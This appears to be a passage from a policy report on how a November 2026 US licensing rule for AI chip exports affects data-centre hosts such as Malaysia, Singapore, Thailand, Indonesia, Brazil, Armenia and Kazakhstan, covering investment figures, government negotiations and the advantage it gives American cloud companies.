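Firebird's position raises a milder version of this concern. Nvidia intends to invest in the company, as the American cloud firm CoreWeave did earlier in 2026. A supplier that owns part of a customer has a reason to fill that customer's orders first. A local start-up in Armenia would have to compete for chips as well as for a licence. Firebird's supporters would answer that Nvidia's money made it possible to build in a market that larger cloud companies had ignored.

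### Dependence on Washington and Nvidia

The agreements also leave hosts dependent on others. G42 may have to give up majority control of a company that the Emirates built as a national champion. Armenia is hosting machines that an American company owns and that mostly serve foreigners. If relations with Washington worsened, the owner could stop the service or refuse to expand it.

The Gulf states also learned how much they depend on a single supplier when Jensen Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, though they would lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to compliance. Huang's return removed the immediate uncertainty.

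Supporters of the agreements reply that Armenia's realistic alternative was almost no advanced chips. Even 20% of Firebird's first site gives Armenian researchers and companies access to about 1,200 B200s, and the country can collect taxes and train engineers. The argument is strongest while the host contributes little itself. It would be weaker for Kazakhstan if the government built power plants for a gigawatt of data centres and the chips for the later phases never received licences.

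Kazakhstan has tried to keep other options open. *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the country has discussed Data Center Valley with Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati investor Mubadala. AiSeek reports that Kazakhstan takes part in Chinese-led AI initiatives as well as American ones. Having several possible tenants protects a host if one company fails, but not if US policy changes, because they would all need American chips.

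## Southeast Asian hosts and Brazil after the November 2026 rule

The Gulf states, Armenia and Kazakhstan already needed licences when they began bargaining for chips. Most companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could buy them without a licence until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for all five countries. American-owned buyers there are still exempt if their suppliers file reports. Malaysia is the main case because it had committed a large part of its economy to data centres, many of which served Chinese companies.

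### Malaysia's industry before the rule

In 2021 Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit of data-centre investment, 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) for 86 data-centre and cloud-computing projects, which was 35.2% of the total, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. According to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026), these are approved projects, some of which are still under construction. The industry's present capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts, or 6% of that demand. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but most of the approved capacity clearly has not been built yet. People in the industry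 estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market.

Approvals may have been slowing before BIS released the rule in mid-November. Teoh gives 95.8 billion ringgit for the first half of 2026, which leaves 27.7 billion for the third quarter if both figures use the same categories. That would be down from an average of 47.9 billion in the first two quarters. The rule can't explain that drop, though it may mean little, since a few large projects can swing a quarterly figure.

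### Effects before and after the rule

The Megaspeed affair affected Malaysian markets about a week before the rule did. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value between 10 and 13 November as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. An analyst with commercial ties to YTL told Teoh that the consequences would be significant if Megaspeed used a meaningful part of YTL's capacity, but didn't claim to know how much it used.

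In the same week, banking executives said lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. They expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. One executive, who works on some of the stalled deals, said no lender would finance a company under US investigation. He had little reason to exaggerate the trouble, because he would gain if those deals went ahead.

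After the rule, Nvidia temporarily paused server shipments to the region while it adapted its procedures, according to researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a Bangkok think tank. Their study appears in bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026). In Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, the property consultant Samuel Tan told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. He expects projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money.

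| When | Effect | Who reported it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 November | YTL Power lost 5.5 billion ringgit of market value | Share prices | Possible exposure to Megaspeed |
| By 13 November | About half of financing deals stalled | Bankers, at least one of them working on such deals | Megaspeed and the US controls that people expected |
| After the rule | Nvidia paused server shipments | TDRI researchers | The rule |
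| By 25 November | Investors in Johor became more cautious | A property consultant | The rule and the Megaspeed blacklisting |
| By 25 November | Forecast that up to half of signed capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" | An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project, based in Shanghai | The rule |

### Would half the planned capacity disappear?

The forecast in the last row comes from one anonymous person, whose interests are hard to judge. He told Mustaffa that operators may have signed for large amounts of electricity and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. The forecast of "up to half" therefore assumes that all the Chinese demand disappears and no other clients replace it. He also said a fixed energy price could be worth more to an operator than the penalty for leaving the power unused, so some of the signed capacity might never have opened even without the rule.

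Part of the Chinese demand can continue without a licence. Each data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers. If all 117 Malaysian projects were open, unconnected and serving Chinese customers up to that limit, they could provide about 89,000. Including cooling, those chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, about a seventh of the 700 megawatts that people in the industry attribute to the Chinese market today. Some of that 700 megawatts powers ordinary processors, which the limit doesn't cover. Malaysian sites also host social media and online shopping services, and BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from the limit.

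Large Chinese training clusters are therefore the most exposed, especially those not yet built. BIS could still license some of them, but a bank deciding on a loan now can't count on that.

The November 2026 rule's effect on DayOne's campus at Nusajaya, which comes closer than any other site in the region to having a frontier volume of chips, depends on who owns the chips. DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore and began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Additional chips need a licence if DayOne or another non-American company owns them, but not if an American tenant does.

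### Malaysia's talks with Washington

Johari's first advice was to comply. On 18 November he told Reuters that American chips were strategic assets and that the new rules would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The same day, he told Malaysian media that he was asking the US embassy and trade officials to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. Industry leaders and economists also called for government guidance and support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

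Malaysia has cooperated on enforcement since then. It has told data centres to avoid the blacklisted Megaspeed companies and, as The News International reported, asked Washington who imports Nvidia's chips. Johari said on 18 November that he had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports and would need shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept similar restrictions on companies from other countries. He said Chinese firms must remain free to invest in Malaysia and produce chips there for their own market. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had already told President Trump,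 Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer this.

Anwar's reported remarks were about chips made in Malaysia, while the new licence requirement in the November rule covers AI chips that enter Malaysia or change hands there. The rule doesn't require American factories in Malaysia to send their output only to the United States, and it doesn't forbid Chinese investment. Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks, which would explain Greer's part in them, or he may have conflated the two.

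Anwar also said the American condition was subject to "existing agreements", without naming them. He may have meant the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two countries signed in October 2025. Malaysia agreed in it to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American controls. US officials could argue that this already commits Malaysia to more than Anwar now accepts. The agreement did not protect Malaysia's own access to chips, since BIS added the country to the licence list about 13 months later.

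Anwar's refusal would do the United States little harm on data centres, because Malaysia can keep welcoming Chinese investors and BIS can keep refusing them Nvidia chips. But the refusal protects foreign investment that is valuable to Malaysia. Mustaffa reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore, with about 38 billion each.

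Anwar's main leverage is the American companies in Malaysia. American chipmakers have factories there that produce for export, and Google has a $15 billion project. The chipmakers have a reason to oppose a trade dispute, but Google has less reason to lobby against a licence requirement that exempts it.

### Singapore seeks trusted access

Sales figures overstate Singapore's stake. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, cites 2025 statistics showing that companies in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue, but only 1% of the chips stayed in the country. The licence requirement depends mainly on where the chips go, so a Singaporean company that buys servers for a data centre in India doesn't need a licence merely because it pays from Singapore.

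Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could manage the effect of the US curbs on chips passing through the country. *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* (Yeo, 2026) reports that he was more worried about local companies and data centres. He offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, as the government had done at Megaspeed in June 2025.

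In return, Singapore wants what its digital minister, Josephine Teo, calls "trusted access". It began consulting affected companies and US officials as soon as BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). On 17 November, Teo and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for users in Singapore, but neither side has said what these would be. One possible model is the Emirates' list of approved buyers. Singapore could also offer better customs records than most countries on the licence list.

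Singapore also hosts about 6,000 American companies, which may have helped it for a while. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore to the list several times, until his department was criticized. If the report is right, good relations delayed the requirement but couldn't prevent it once Megaspeed had become a political scandal.

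Tariffs complicate the talks. On 25 November Greer concluded that manufacturing policies in 14 economies, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, unfairly burdened American commerce. Wong warned that the tariff on Singaporean goods could rise to 20% (IANS, *Singapore PM calls US excess-capacity tariff case 'misguided and wrong'*, 2026). He wants an agreement to lower tariffs but won't give up control of Singapore's economic and trade policy to get one (Subhani, *US claims of Singapore’s excess capacity are ‘misguided and wrong’*, 2026). Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026) that the chip rules matter more to the relationship, because they show Washington acting alone on security even when this harms its partners.

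### Thailand's official optimism

Thai officials have played down the rule. The central bank had not finished its assessment but expects limited effects if Thai businesses can meet the US requirements, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). Narit Therdsteerasukdi, the head of the Board of Investment, said the rule should not affect investment in Thailand. In bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), he argues that Thailand's main digital investors are American and that its regional rivals face the same terms. His agency approved the projects, so he has an interest in defending them. His second argument holds only for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, since ordinary buyers in India and the Philippines need no destination licence.

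Thailand's commerce ministry said that only 0.7% of the country's chip imports come from the United States, bangkokbiznews reported. US law also covers Nvidia chips that arrive from Taiwan, so the low share gives Thailand little protection from the controls. The ministry has asked Washington to clarify the licensing criteria and the exemptions.

TDRI's researchers are less optimistic. They studied 42 data-centre projects that Thailand approved between 2024 and 2026, worth over 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion), and sorted them by risk:

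- **High risk:** at least two projects with Chinese parents, worth 95 billion baht, or 12.7% of the total. BIS will probably refuse them advanced chips, so their owners may have to shrink, redesign or cancel them.
- **Medium risk:** 17 projects by Thai companies and foreign partners, worth 322 billion baht, or 42.9%. They can apply for licences but have to pay for applications and customer checks.
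- **Low risk:** American companies such as Amazon and Google, which only have to support monthly reports.

Some projects outside the first group may belong in it, because the Board of Investment's data show ten projects with Chinese parents.

TDRI and the Board of Investment agree that American companies are well placed. The board therefore does not worry about total investment, but TDRI worries about the other investors and a market in which a few large American companies own most of the computing power.

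### Indonesia and Brazil

In Indonesia, Oracle can keep expanding its Batam site without a destination licence, but the telecoms company Indosat now needs one for any new chips. If Indosat still serves its Shanghai customer on the scale reported in 2025, it also needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. Indonesia's leverage lies mostly outside computing. The country is the world's largest nickel producer, and American manufacturers want sources of battery metals that don't depend on China.

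The rule matters to Brazil mainly because of future projects. In late 2025 TikTok, whose parent ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, announced that it would invest with Brazilian partners in a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. If ByteDance bought the chips, BIS would review its licence application with a presumption of denial. If a Brazilian partner bought them, it would need a destination licence, even if it used them only for TikTok's video recommendations, which are probably exempt from the limit on Chinese customers. An American owner could avoid both requirements for that use.

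Brazil has abundant renewable electricity and the largest known reserves of rare earths outside China, so it has something to offer Washington. It isn't among the 14 economies in Greer's November case, though the United States opened a separate trade investigation of Brazil in 2025.

### Why American cloud companies gain

The exclusion for American-owned buyers saves them time as well as paperwork. Suppose a Thai company and Amazon each want 1,000 B300s for a data centre in Bangkok. Amazon's supplier can ship as soon as it has the chips, while the Thai company's supplier first needs a licence. The average BIS application took 62 days in 2025. At $4 an hour each, 1,000 fully rented B300s earn $96,000 a day, so a wait of that length would put the Thai company about $6 million behind in revenue. It would also rent out older chips for more of its contract.

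An unnamed source in the Thai technology industry, cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), said that American cloud companies would face the least disruption. The article adds that some business customers may move to them for more certain access to new chips. A local company that loses customers this way would have more trouble financing its next order, because it would have fewer customers to show a bank. Amazon can pay for a data centre out of worldwide revenue, but a smaller company usually has to borrow against the project itself.

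BIS could deter smuggling without putting every local company in the slower group. It could exempt Thai or Malaysian operators that pass an audit and file the same monthly reports, as its validated end user programme already allows in principle.

### What hosts can still control

A host government may want computing power that local institutions own, so that they can decide who uses it and keep running it if a foreign supplier leaves. The rule makes this the slow option for Nvidia chips:

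| Arrangement in one of the five countries | Destination licence for the chips? | Who decides how they are used? |
|---|---|---|
| A local company buys Nvidia chips | Yes | The local company, within the licence conditions |
| A local company rents a building and power to an American cloud company | No, if the seller reports | The American company |
| A local company rents chips from an American cloud company | No, if the seller reports | The American company, within its contract |
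| A local company buys Huawei chips | No, but US officials warn of legal risk | The local company |

The second arrangement brings rent, tax revenue and some jobs, but TDRI warns that data centres reserve a lot of electricity and water while employing few people directly. A host could also ask for a share of the computing capacity. If Indonesia persuaded Oracle to reserve 20% of its Batam site for local users, as Firebird has done in Armenia, those users would get access to the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s, though Oracle would still own the chips.

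A Thai university now needs a licence to buy even a single server with eight H100s. The diffusion rule would have let it buy up to 1,700 a year without one, but BIS removed that exception in November. TDRI doesn't think a Thai chip factory is a realistic solution in the short term, because it would still depend on machines, technology and software from the United States and its allies. It recommends a "Small AI" strategy that relies less on expensive hardware. That could meet many of the needs of Thai companies and ministries, but it would mean giving up on training frontier models in Thailand.
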